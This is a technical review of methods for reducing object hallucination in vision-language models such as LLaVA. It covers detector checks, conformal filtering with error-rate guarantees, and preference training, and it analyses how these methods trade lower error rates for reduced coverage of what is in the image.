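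Qin and colleagues show that SIRA's gains on POPE don't come from simply answering "yes" or "no" more often. But SIRA always chooses the most likely word, and its results look less impressive beside those from the SSAV study. Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the table gives average accuracy over the same three photo collections.

| Absent objects in the questions | Original model, SIRA study | With SIRA | Original model, SSAV study | With SSAV |
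|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.5% | 89.3% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Common | 80.0% | 84.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| Often seen with objects in the photo | 76.0% | 80.3% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

LLaVA with SIRA did about as well as LLaVA without any correction in the other study. One likely explanation is that the original model in the SIRA study sampled its words, in which case much of the gain on these questions came from no longer sampling. The AMBER results are more convincing because an unusually weak baseline can't explain the improvement. The original model's error rate on AMBER was slightly lower in the SIRA study (33.7%) than in the test by Wu and colleagues (36.4%).

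A detector isn't fully independent either. LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, and OWL-ViT's encoders had the same kind of training. Both models could therefore mistake the same napkin for a fork, and the detector could match all four differently worded queries to that napkin. Ren and colleagues plan to test other detectors and combinations of them, which would help most if the detectors were trained on different data.

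## Filtering claims to a chosen error rate: ConfLVLM and IntroConformal

SSAV compares each object's score with a fixed threshold, so its users can't know in advance how many errors will get through. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets a developer choose a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and uses examples with known answers to find a threshold that meets it. But the chosen rate applies only to the text that remains, so a filter can meet it by deleting nearly everything.

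### Setting a threshold with 99 images

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set, a collection of images for which someone has already checked every claim in the model's descriptions. A claim is a short statement that is true or false on its own, so the filter can check colors and actions as well as objects. The method also needs a score for each claim, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be true. Here is an invented description of one calibration image:

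| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog. | 0.91 | yes |
| There is a ball. | 0.84 | yes |
| The dog is running. | 0.70 | yes |
| There is a bench. | 0.62 | no |
| The dog has a leash. | 0.55 | yes |
| It is raining. | 0.30 | no |

The highest-scoring false claim about this image scores 0.62, so the threshold must be 0.62 to remove every false claim. The filter then deletes everything that scores 0.62 or less, including the true claim about the leash. For an image without false claims, the lowest possible threshold is enough.

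Suppose there are 99 calibration images, and at most 10% of filtered descriptions may contain a false claim. A program works out the threshold that each image needs and sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest. The filter uses the value at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

Here n is the number of calibration images, α is the maximum error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th value is 0.78, the filter keeps only the claims in each new description that score above 0.78. In the example, only the dog and the ball would remain.

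This works because, if a new image resembles the 99 others, the threshold it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In the first 90 places, that threshold is no higher than the filter's, so the filter deletes every false claim, while in the last ten at least one false claim remains. The chance of a description without errors is therefore 90%. For a 5% error rate, the filter would use the 95th value. If that were 0.88, only the claim about the dog would remain.

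The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new image in with the calibration images wouldn't change any probabilities. It doesn't depend on how the model works or how good the scores are. Even random scores would give a valid guarantee, but the threshold would be so high that the filter would remove almost all the text. Better scores let the filter keep more text under the same guarantee.

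### ConfLVLM

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this method to vision-language models. Their system, ConfLVLM, has four steps:

1. The vision-language model writes a response to the image.
2. A language model, usually the one inside the vision-language model, splits the response into short, self-contained claims.
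3. A program scores each claim and deletes those at or below the threshold.
4. The language model merges the remaining claims into a text, with instructions to reuse their wording and add nothing.

The user sees only the merged text. If no claim passes, the system abstains, meaning that it returns nothing.

They tested eight models on three tasks: describing COCO photos, writing reports on chest X-rays and reading scanned invoices. Each task had about 500 images, which were randomly split 50 times into 400 for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labelled the claims as true or false, and its labels agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 1,182 claims about photos. For the photos, each claim's score was its similarity to the image according to CLIP, the model behind LLaVA's image encoder.

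The table shows results for photos, with the maximum error rate set to 10%. The last column is calculated from the column before it and the reported F1 scores, which combine the two.

| Model | Responses with an error, before | After | Share of false claims deleted | Share of deleted claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% |
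| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% |

In Li and colleagues' results, filtering reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 responses with at least one false claim from 87.8% to 10.0%. They call these figures the error rate of claims in their abstract, but only about a third of the model's individual claims were false before filtering. The "true positive rate" of 95.3% is the share of false claims that the filter deleted, so it doesn't measure how many true claims the filter kept.

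It kept very few. Random deletion, which Li and colleagues tested for comparison, removes false claims in proportion to how common they are, and its results imply that about 33 in every 100 of LLaVA's claims were false. The total number of claims that ConfLVLM deleted per 100 is then roughly

0.953 × 33 / 0.343 ≈ 92

About 60 of these were true. The estimate is rough because it combines rounded averages, but it suggests the filter deleted about nine-tenths of what LLaVA wrote.

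This problem also occurs with more accurate models. About 95% of the claims that ConfLVLM deleted from GPT-4o-mini's responses were true, roughly what random deletion would produce. The guarantee still held because it doesn't depend on the quality of the score.

Developers can keep more text by tolerating some errors. In the X-ray reports, a claim that contradicts the physicians' report counts for 3 points, and less serious errors count for 1 or 2. For MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft, raising the permitted total from 0 to 3 points cut the share of empty reports by more than half. But the 3-point limit also allows one contradiction of the physicians' report, which could be dangerous.

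### IntroConformal

A better score would let a filter keep more text without weakening the guarantee. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) take the scores in *IntroConformal* from the vision-language model itself. They argue that a separate verifier complicates deployment, and that a model can assign a high probability to the words of a false claim as it writes them. They also found that CLIP was poor at telling true claims from false ones. Its AUROC was 63% for LLaVA-1.5's claims about photos and only 51% to 52% for those of four newer models, which is barely better than guessing.

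Their main score comes from a direct question. The program gives the model the image and a single claim and asks, "Based on the image, is the following statement true?" It then reads the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This score reached an AUROC of 82% for LLaVA-1.5 and 70% to 76% for the newer models. They also measured how much the model's internal vectors change between its later layers and its last ones, but this did little better than guessing. The question can work because a model sometimes rejects its own claims, as Sun and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5. It is less likely to catch errors that come from misreading the image.

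IntroConformal also offers a guarantee called conformal risk control, which limits the average share of false claims among those left in a response after filtering. ConfLVLM, at its strictest setting, instead limits how often a response contains any false claim. Under conformal risk control, one false claim among ten counts as an error of 10% rather than a complete failure, and an empty response counts as 0%.

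To choose a threshold, the program computes this average on the calibration images. It then adds a margin, because the average for new images could be higher:

upper limit = average + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 400 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so a threshold passes the 10% test only if the average is 4.6% or less. The program picks the lowest threshold that passes.

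With up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, one could easily pass by luck. Atabuzzaman and colleagues correct for this, which raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 10% to 17%. A 10% guarantee was impossible with these settings because the corrected margin alone is 12.4 points. More calibration images or fewer candidate thresholds would reduce this margin. The filter's average error rate was 7.5% or less in every test, below the guaranteed limit.

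The table compares the two systems on photos. "Empty" is the share of responses from which the filter deleted every claim.

| Model | Empty, ConfLVLM | Empty, IntroConformal | F1, ConfLVLM | F1, IntroConformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% | 0.504 | 0.581 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 65% | 23% | 0.401 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 51% | 13% | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 0% | 0.247 | 0.316 |
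| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30% | 0% | 0.150 | 0.202 |

The looser guarantee could explain part of the improvement, since a filter that may leave some false claims in a response can delete less. One result for LLaVA-1.5 suggests that this isn't the main reason. Every remaining claim was true in 91% of IntroConformal's responses and 90% of ConfLVLM's, so IntroConformal met about the same strict standard with fewer than half as many empty responses.

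If about a third of LLaVA's claims were false in both tests, the reported figures imply roughly these results for every 100 claims:

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 67 | 33 |
| After ConfLVLM | 7 | 2 |
| After IntroConformal | 22 | 1 |

IntroConformal kept about three times as many true claims but still deleted two-thirds of the true claims. In one example, LLaVA described a pizza on a table with a wine glass. The claim about the glass was true but scored 0.927, just below the threshold of 0.940, so the filter deleted it. The filter also correctly deleted claims about cups and a person in the background, none of which were in the image. The remaining text described only a pizza with olives on a white plate.

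The Qwen models have low F1 scores because the filter deleted many true claims, not because it missed most of the false ones. It deleted 79% of Qwen3-VL's false claims, but 88% of all the claims it deleted were true, because the model made few errors. A filter can therefore remove a lot of correct detail even when it leaves no response empty.

IntroConformal, which uses the model's own score, didn't always leave fewer responses empty than ConfLVLM. On LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of particular kinds of birds, cars and dogs, it left 78% of responses empty, compared with 61% for ConfLVLM. On invoices it did better, leaving 40% of LLaVA's responses empty, compared with 77% for ConfLVLM.

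### Empty responses count as correct

Both systems count an empty response as a success because it contains no false claims. ConfLVLM's 10% error rate therefore understates the error rate among the descriptions a user would receive. If 57% of the responses for LLaVA-1.5 were empty and 10.2% contained an error, about 24% of the remaining 43% contained a false claim. For IntroConformal, the same calculation gives about 12%.

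The same thing happens in text-only systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o-mini with a 95% target. After filtering, 97.2% of responses had no unsupported claims, which met the target, but only 10.8% contained any text. Of those, 78.5% were fully supported.

The trade-off between accuracy and giving any answer also appears with a more recent model, GPT-6 Luna. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), filtering with a 95% target raised the share of its non-empty answers that were fully supported from 65.3% to 89.1% on one set of questions, but left only 17.2% of the answers with any text.

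Empty responses also complicate comparisons with other filters. Li and colleagues ran Woodpecker, which rewrites text, on 100 photos and found that 41% of its responses were free of errors, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM. An empty response counts as free of errors, so this comparison is weak evidence of which system gives a reader more correct information.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose measures that expose the problem. These include the share of responses that aren't empty, the accuracy of those responses alone, and whether the text left after filtering contains enough correct information to answer the question. Image descriptions have no single question to answer, so the natural equivalent would be how much of the image's content the description covers. Neither ConfLVLM nor IntroConformal guarantees any level of coverage.

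A guarantee can also leave empty responses out of the calculation. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) limits the share of false claims among all the claims that the filter keeps, so deleting a whole description doesn't improve the result. Xu, Wu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,563 images and took one object claim from each description. Of these claims, 20.6% were false. The filter could keep only 24% of the claims under a limit of 10%, and none under a limit of 5%.

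### An average over all images

A 90% guarantee is an average over images, so the chance of a correct description can be lower for some kinds of image. Suppose 80% of a user's photos are simple, and the filter's output is error-free for 97% of them. The other 20% show crowded scenes, and the output is error-free for only 62% of those. The average is still 90%, but someone who photographs only busy streets would find errors in more than a third of the descriptions.

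Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only on average and mention medical care, where a system should work equally well for different groups of patients. A developer could set a separate threshold for each known group, but would need enough calibration images from each.

The average can also hide large differences between kinds of claims. Xu and colleagues score a claim by how much more probability the model assigns it with the image than with a black one. This works fairly well for objects but hardly works for claims that one object is to the left of another (57% AUROC), because removing the image lowers the probability of "left" and "right" about equally.

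They raised the AUROC to 77% by comparing a claim's probability for the original image with its probability for the mirror image. A correct claim about left and right becomes false in the mirror image, so its probability should fall. Turning the image upside down didn't work for claims about above and below, probably because upside-down scenes are rare in training data. They found no useful score for number, color or relative size either, so the filter has to delete nearly all claims of these kinds. A description that meets its error target might therefore mention a car but not its color.

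The guarantee also depends on the labels in the calibration set. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly reversed 15% of the labels, the filter became stricter, and the share of empty responses rose from 25% to 77%. These random mistakes led the filter to remove more text but didn't increase errors. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because if the labels always missed a certain kind of error, the threshold could be too low, and the guarantee would hold only when measured against the faulty labels.

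### When the images change

The ranking argument fails if new images differ from the calibration images in ways that affect the scores. A threshold set on clear COCO photos might be too low for the blurred, badly framed pictures that blind people sometimes take. If false claims about those pictures score higher, more of them will pass, and the filter's output won't show that the error rate has risen.

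Chen and colleagues tested this kind of failure on text. They calibrated a filter with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to the output of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With some scores, accuracy fell below the target, especially on math problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding a similar share of false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter left many more answers empty. A developer also wouldn't normally know how many such claims to expect.

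A new version of the vision-language model can cause the same problem, so Atabuzzaman and colleagues recommend recalibrating after every update. Li and colleagues suggest refreshing the calibration set regularly and giving less weight to older examples. Both approaches require a steady supply of labelled images. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Tian and Xie (2026) set a threshold without labelled claims by comparing the model's responses to two noisy copies of an image. However, their argument relies on a symmetry that they describe as approximate.

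Even a change that improves the scores can break the error-rate guarantee. Before their filter deletes a claim, Xu and colleagues have a program enlarge five overlapping parts of the image, score the claim on each and keep the highest score. This helps with small objects, but it also raises the scores of false claims. With the old threshold, the error rate exceeded its limit in all 300 random splits of the data.

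Recalibrating with the new scores restored the guarantee. The table shows the share of claims from LLaVA's own descriptions that the filter could keep.

| Maximum share of false claims | Original image only | With enlarged parts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 74% |

The closer look helped only at the 10% limit. The 20% limit was almost as high as LLaVA's original error rate of 20.6%, so the filter could keep most claims without it.

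### Claims that depend on other claims

These filters judge each claim separately, so they can leave a text where every statement is true but some no longer make sense. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, studied this in solutions to math problems. In one example, a solution contains two expressions for the slope of a line and sets them equal. An ordinary conformal filter deleted the second expression but kept the equation. The equation was correct, but a reader couldn't tell where it came from.

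They proposed a stricter standard, coherent factuality, under which each step must follow from the problem, known facts and the steps before it. To meet it, they have GPT-4o draw a graph that links each step to the steps it relies on. The filter keeps a step only if it also keeps all the steps it relies on, and they calibrate the threshold with this rule in place. On competition math problems, 90% of the filtered solutions met the standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims.

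Keeping related steps together also made the remaining text more useful. When the researchers gave GPT solutions filtered this way and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10.9%. With solutions from the ordinary filter, it fell only to 16.6%.

The method may not work as well for image descriptions. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on short biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. Many image descriptions also contain facts that don't depend on one another, such as the presence of a dog and a tree in the same photo. ConfLVLM's instruction to write self-contained claims also prevents some problems, such as an "it" that refers to a deleted object.

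But some details matter only in combination. Suppose a description makes three true claims: a boy is standing on a chair, he is reaching for a jar, and the chair is tipping over. If the filter deletes the first claim, the other two are still true, but the reader no longer learns that the boy is about to fall.

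## Training on detector verdicts, and the objects a trained model stops naming

A filter has to check every text a model writes. Developers can instead use a detector during training to teach the model not to name absent objects. The trained model then needs no detector and writes as fast as before. However, it is harder to notice which objects the model has learned not to mention, because there is no unfiltered text to compare with its output, as there is with a filter.

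### Learning from pairs

Most of these methods use preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other. Here the better text names only objects that are in the image, and the worse one names something that isn't. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual form, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and minimizes this loss for each pair:

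loss = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

Here x is the image and the prompt, y₊ is the better text, and y₋ is the worse one. The model being trained assigns a text the probability π, and the frozen copy assigns it π₀. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy.

For example, two sentences about the dog photo might be "A dog runs after a ball" and "A dog runs past a bench". Before training, each sentence has the same probability under both models, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the first sentence and halves that of the second, the loss falls to 0.63 with β = 0.1.

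The loss depends only on how much the first sentence's probability changes relative to the second's. It would also be 0.63 if the first sentence kept its original probability and the second fell to a quarter of its original probability, or if the first fell to a half and the second to an eighth. A model can therefore reduce the loss while becoming less likely to write either sentence, including the one about the ball that is in the photo.

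### How SENTINEL builds its pairs

SENTINEL, a method that Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, collects such pairs without human labels. It works through a description one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A program extracts the concrete nouns from each candidate.
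3. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, search the image for each object. If both find it, the object counts as factual. If neither does, it counts as hallucinated. If they disagree, it counts as uncertain and plays no part in the training data.
4. A candidate with only factual objects becomes the better sentence of a pair, and one with a hallucinated object becomes the worse sentence.
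5. The program adds the better sentence to the description and returns to the first step.

Suppose the description so far is "A dog runs across the grass." One candidate adds a ball, which both detectors find, and another adds a bench, which neither finds. These two candidates form a pair. If another candidate adds a half-hidden leash that only one detector finds, SENTINEL does not use the leash as evidence either way.

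The loss is the DPO loss, except that the input x also includes the sentences written so far. Both sentences in a pair continue the same text, so the model learns from the point where the error begins. When Peng and colleagues used standard DPO on whole captions instead, 10.1% of the trained model's responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 4.3% for their version.

They also prefer better sentences that mention at least one object already in the description. These gave slightly better results with fewer examples than sentences that mentioned only new objects.

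### Early errors and later ones

SENTINEL works sentence by sentence because captions tend to mention fewer real objects and more hallucinated ones toward the end. Peng and colleagues found this pattern by recording the position of each object in a set of captions, and other studies have found it in many models.

When a model had to replace its second sentence with one free of hallucinated objects and continue from there, the later sentences contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than in the ordinary captions. Correcting the third sentence had a similar effect. Some late errors therefore seem to follow from earlier ones, so preventing an early error can prevent later ones.

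The training results point the same way. The researchers varied the text that came before each pair and measured the share of responses with a hallucinated object:

| Text before each pair | Responses with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Sentences that passed the detectors | 4.3% |
| The model's ordinary output | 8.6% |
| Sentences with a hallucinated object | 14.3% |

### What SENTINEL achieved

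Peng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 pairs from about 4,000 images. They tested it on AMBER and on Object HalBench, a set of COCO images with several prompts for detailed descriptions.

| Measure | Original model | After SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with an error | 52.7% | 4.3% |
| Object HalBench, wrong mentions | 28.0% | 2.6% |
| AMBER, wrong objects | 8.4% | 2.9% |
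| AMBER, descriptions with an error | 35.5% | 14.6% |

The figure in the first row fell by about 92% and the figure in the third by about 65%. The model's general abilities did not decline. Its score on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about many kinds of image, rose from 31.0 to 32.6, and its accuracy on two other sets of image questions hardly changed.

Much of the benefit came from using two detectors. In a comparison of detectors on Object HalBench, 14.3% of responses contained errors after training with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO-World alone, and 6.6% with both. Dropping the uncertain objects also helped. In the main setup, the error rate was 4.3% without them, 8.3% when they counted as hallucinated, and 10.3% when they counted as factual. Training can skip uncertain objects because there are always more images, but a filter has to keep or delete every object in the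 text.

Before training a model, Peng and colleagues used Grounding DINO as a filter. The model wrote five candidates for each sentence, Grounding DINO checked them, and the program kept one that passed. This was slow, and 33.5% of responses still contained an error, compared with 14.3% for a model trained on Grounding DINO's verdicts alone. The trained model may have learned a general rule from the examples, or it may have learned to name fewer objects. AMBER's coverage score would help distinguish these explanations, but the main results for SENTINEL leave it out.

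### CHAIR-DPO and RLAIF-V

CHAIR-DPO is a simpler method, and its paper reports a coverage score. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team had a model write two answers to each prompt and used a detector trained on the 80 COCO classes to list the objects in the image. The answer with the lower CHAIRᵢ, the share of object mentions that are wrong, became the preferred answer in the pair. The team discarded ties, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

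The table shows how the results on AMBER depend on β. A lower β lets the model move further from the original.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wrong objects | Descriptions with an error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 3.8% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 3.2% | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| β = 0.2 | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.6% |

Each step that reduced errors also reduced coverage. This is likely when answers are ranked by CHAIRᵢ alone, because an answer with one correct object ranks above an answer with nine correct objects and one wrong one.

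In one example from Compagnoni and colleagues, LLaVA described a woman painting a wall and added two people and a chair that weren't there. The trained model left these out and mentioned the woman's glasses. It also dropped the mention of a couch in the background, which Compagnoni and colleagues don't list among the errors.

They consider the loss of about five points acceptable, and other methods have lost far more. In their comparison, the method from *Generate, but Verify* reduced the share of descriptions with an error to 10.2%, but its coverage was only 26.9%.

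RLAIF-V takes its preferences from openly available AI models instead of a detector. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it left errors in 7.8% of responses on Object HalBench and had slightly fewer wrong objects on AMBER than SENTINEL (2.8%). But accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, fell from the original model's 46.9% to 35.4%.

### Long captions with fewer objects

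*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much such training reduces coverage. It compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four publicly released versions trained with preference optimization. Two were RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO. The other two were CSR, which learns from the model's own ratings of its answers combined with CLIP scores, and HA-DPO, whose rejected texts contain deliberately inserted hallucinations. All five models described the same 500 COCO images.

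| Model | Wrong mentions (CHAIRᵢ) | Recall | Distinct objects per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 83.5 |

RLAIF-V cut wrong mentions by about three-quarters, but its captions named a third fewer distinct objects despite being slightly longer than the originals. Objects are counted by COCO class, so two dogs count once.

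Lee also reports that 26.4% of the distinct objects named by the original model were wrong, compared with 7.4% for RLAIF-V. These figures imply that the average caption went from about 0.85 false objects to 0.16, and from about 2.36 real ones to 2.00. RLAIF-V therefore stopped naming about one real object for every two false ones.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on the reader. F1, calculated over distinct objects, changed by less than two points for all four models, and none of the changes was statistically significant, but CSR's score fell significantly on a second set of 500 images. By this measure, training changed the balance between the two kinds of error without clearly improving the models overall.

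### How much early stopping can reproduce

To find out how much of the improvement could come simply from naming fewer objects, Lee had the original model stop writing sooner so that it also named fewer.

Earlier work had linked hallucination to when a model stops generating text. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) removed the 20% of a model's training data that most harmed its ability to end a text. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell by 23.7%, although the average length of the training texts hardly changed.

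A model ends its text by generating an end-of-text token, which is an option at every step. Lee added a constant, the end-of-text bias, to this token's logit. Suppose that after the third sentence of a caption, the end-of-text token has a log-probability of −1.5 and the most likely other token has −0.3. The model would normally continue, but a bias of 1.2 or more makes it stop.

In Lee's tests, the models always chose the most likely token, so a positive bias only cuts the original caption short. One set of captions is therefore enough to calculate the outcome for every positive bias. Plotting the hallucination rate against recall for all these cuts gives the stopping curve, which shows how often the original model is wrong at each level of coverage.

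For RLAIF-V, the comparison works like this:

- The original model's CHAIRᵢ is 14.39% and RLAIF-V's is 3.39%, a total gain of 10.99 points before rounding.
- The original model reaches RLAIF-V's recall of about 68% when it stops early, and its CHAIRᵢ is then about 7.6%.
- RLAIF-V is still 4.25 points better at this recall.

The stopping share is the part of the total gain that stopping early reproduces:

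1 − 4.25 / 10.99 = 61%

The table gives this share for the three models with large gains. The last column shows the result when the two models match in word count instead of recall.

| Model | First COCO set | Second COCO set | AMBER | First COCO set, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 64% | 14% |
| CSR | 86% | 74% | 103% | 22% |

On the COCO images, stopping early reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain without any training. CSR's share on AMBER was above 100%, which means the original model did slightly better than the trained one at the same coverage. RLAIF-V's share on AMBER was low because it lost much less coverage there, from 51.8% to 50.0%. HA-DPO's total gain was too small to calculate a reliable share.

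Asking the original model for a brief description is a better simple alternative than stopping early. In Lee's test on AMBER, it led to fewer errors at the same coverage. It also led to fewer errors on COCO, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The trained models' captions stayed long, so these results don't show that training taught the models to stop early. At equal recall, their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened originals. The trained models name fewer objects and use the remaining length for other text, so comparing captions at equal length misses most of the effect. RLAIF-V's captions were already longer than the original model's, so matching their length left the original captions unchanged and reproduced none of the gain. Comparing at equal length is more informative when a method makes captions much shorter, as Sandhu and colleagues' changes to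 attention heads did.

Lee's choice of models also affects how far these results apply. Lee left out POVID, another trained version of LLaVA, because it had not lost recall. Omitting it makes the loss look more universal than it is, but POVID is a poor counterexample because it reduced CHAIRᵢ by only 0.72 points and made more errors than the original LLaVA on AMBER. All the models share one base model from 2023, although Lee cites other studies that found lower coverage after similar training, including one on the base model's successor, LLaVA-1.6.

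### Why longer captions don't bring the objects back

Lee tested whether the trained models left out objects simply because they stopped too soon. To make them continue, Lee applied a negative bias to the end-of-text token, which makes it less likely. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words on average but recovered only 9% of the recall lost in training. CSR recovered 4% and RLAIF-V 2%. On AMBER, the three models recovered between 8% and 24%.

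Of the additional object mentions, 94% to 96% repeated an object that the caption had already named. For example, one RLAIF-V caption had already mentioned a person, a tie and a cake, and the added sentence was about the lovely moment the bride and groom were sharing over their cake.

This test did not include SENTINEL, which favors sentences that mention an object already in the description. That could encourage the same behavior, although those sentences can also name new objects.

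Repetition also distorts CHAIRᵢ, because each repeated mention of a real object counts as another correct one. When Lee extended HA-DPO's captions to match the original model's recall, most reached the length limit, and 83% of their object mentions were repeats. CHAIRᵢ was 1.7 points better than the original model's, but the share of distinct objects that were wrong was no lower.

The missing objects were mostly ones the original model had named late. Lee divided the objects in each original caption into thirds by order of first mention. The three trained models dropped 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third but 36% to 51% of those in the last. Hallucinated objects also tend to come late, so training that discourages late objects removes both real and hallucinated ones. For example, a caption will probably still mention a person or a cake in the center of the photo, but it may omit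 a real cup at the edge along with a hallucinated fork.

### The gain that remains

Training still reduced hallucination more than early stopping could. At equal recall on the two COCO sets, RLAIF-V's CHAIRᵢ was 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the original model's, CHAIR-DPO's was 2.4 to 4.6 points lower, and CSR's was 1.3 to 2.5 points lower. Only CSR's reduction on the first set was small enough to be due to chance.

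To see whether this came from better use of the image, Lee measured how likely each trained model was to write the object words in the original model's captions at the points where they appeared. RLAIF-V made the words for hallucinated objects about 1,000 times less likely on average, and the words for real objects about 15 times less likely. With the wrong image, most of that difference disappeared, so RLAIF-V must have been using the image to tell real objects from hallucinated ones. The other three models separated the two only slightly, and no better with the right image than with the wrong one.

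So even RLAIF-V became less likely to name real objects, which the DPO loss allows. It also became less likely to confirm that they were present. On POPE, where "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, its share of "yes" answers fell from 41–44% to 34–35%, depending on the question set, and its accuracy fell by 3.4 to 5.6 points. Lee reproduced that accuracy almost exactly by making the original model answer "yes" equally rarely.

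### Restoring objects from the original caption

The original model still names about half of the COCO objects that the three trained models miss. Lee restored some of them without further training, using a program that compares the original and trained models' captions of the same image and lists the objects that only the original model named. For each object, the program looks up the log-probability that the original model assigned to the word at its first mention. If it is above a threshold, the program adds a sentence such as "There is also a truck in the image." to the trained model's caption.

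For RLAIF-V the threshold was −1.29, a probability of about 28%. Lee chose the thresholds on the first set of images so that recall would return to the original level, and then applied them to the second set:

| Model | Recall after restoration | Wrong distinct objects, before | After | Added objects that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 79.2% | 8.4% | 21.6% | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 79.5% | 7.6% | 25.0% | 41.4% |
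| CSR | 79.7% | 12.2% | 25.8% | 44.6% |
| Original model | 80.1% | 26.9% | – | – |

The program restored almost all of the lost recall, but it also brought back most of the errors. It added 444 objects to RLAIF-V's 500 captions, of which about 199 were real and 245 were false. In one failure on the first set, RLAIF-V had missed a truck in the photo. The program added the truck, but also a car and a fire hydrant that the original model had hallucinated.

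The captions still had fewer errors than the original model's because the trained models' own text was so accurate. At nearly full recall, only RLAIF-V was clearly better than the stopping curve, which is a stricter standard, by 3.1 points. With a higher threshold that regained about half of the lost recall, RLAIF-V was 5.4 points better than the curve and CHAIR-DPO was 4.4 points better. Partial restoration therefore seems more useful.

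The confidence score is the weak part, ranking a real object above a false one only 68% to 69% of the time, close to what Yang and colleagues found for LLaVA's word probabilities. Lee concludes that the candidates need verification. A detector could check them, with only about one object per image, although detectors also tend to miss small objects at the edge of a photo.

### Comparisons at equal length

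Methods that change how a model writes without retraining it often reduce coverage too. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six of them and found that lower hallucination rates usually came with lower recall. Hallucination rate had a correlation of 0.73 with recall on COCO and 0.70 with coverage on AMBER. Only two of the six methods reduced hallucination on COCO while preserving recall, and both came from the same research group. Exceptions outside that study include SIRA, which raised coverage on AMBER while reducing errors.

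Some recent studies try to rule out shorter captions as the explanation for their results. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) adds two fixed vectors to the calculations in four of a model's layers. One shifts the balance between the image and what the model learned in training, and the other between the image and the text. The best direction varied between models, and pushing a model toward the image sometimes increased hallucinations.

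With this method, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object fell from 57.6% to 35.8%. When the researchers cut all captions to their first 64 tokens, the share was still substantially lower than the original for all four models they tested, and F1 was no lower. Checking F1 as well as length makes this a better test than checking length alone, but F1 can stay as high even when coverage falls. On COCO, RLAIF-V's recall was 12 points lower than the original model's, although its F1 was no lower. On AMBER, the method of Wu and colleagues reduced LLaVA's coverage from 49.4% to 46.7%.

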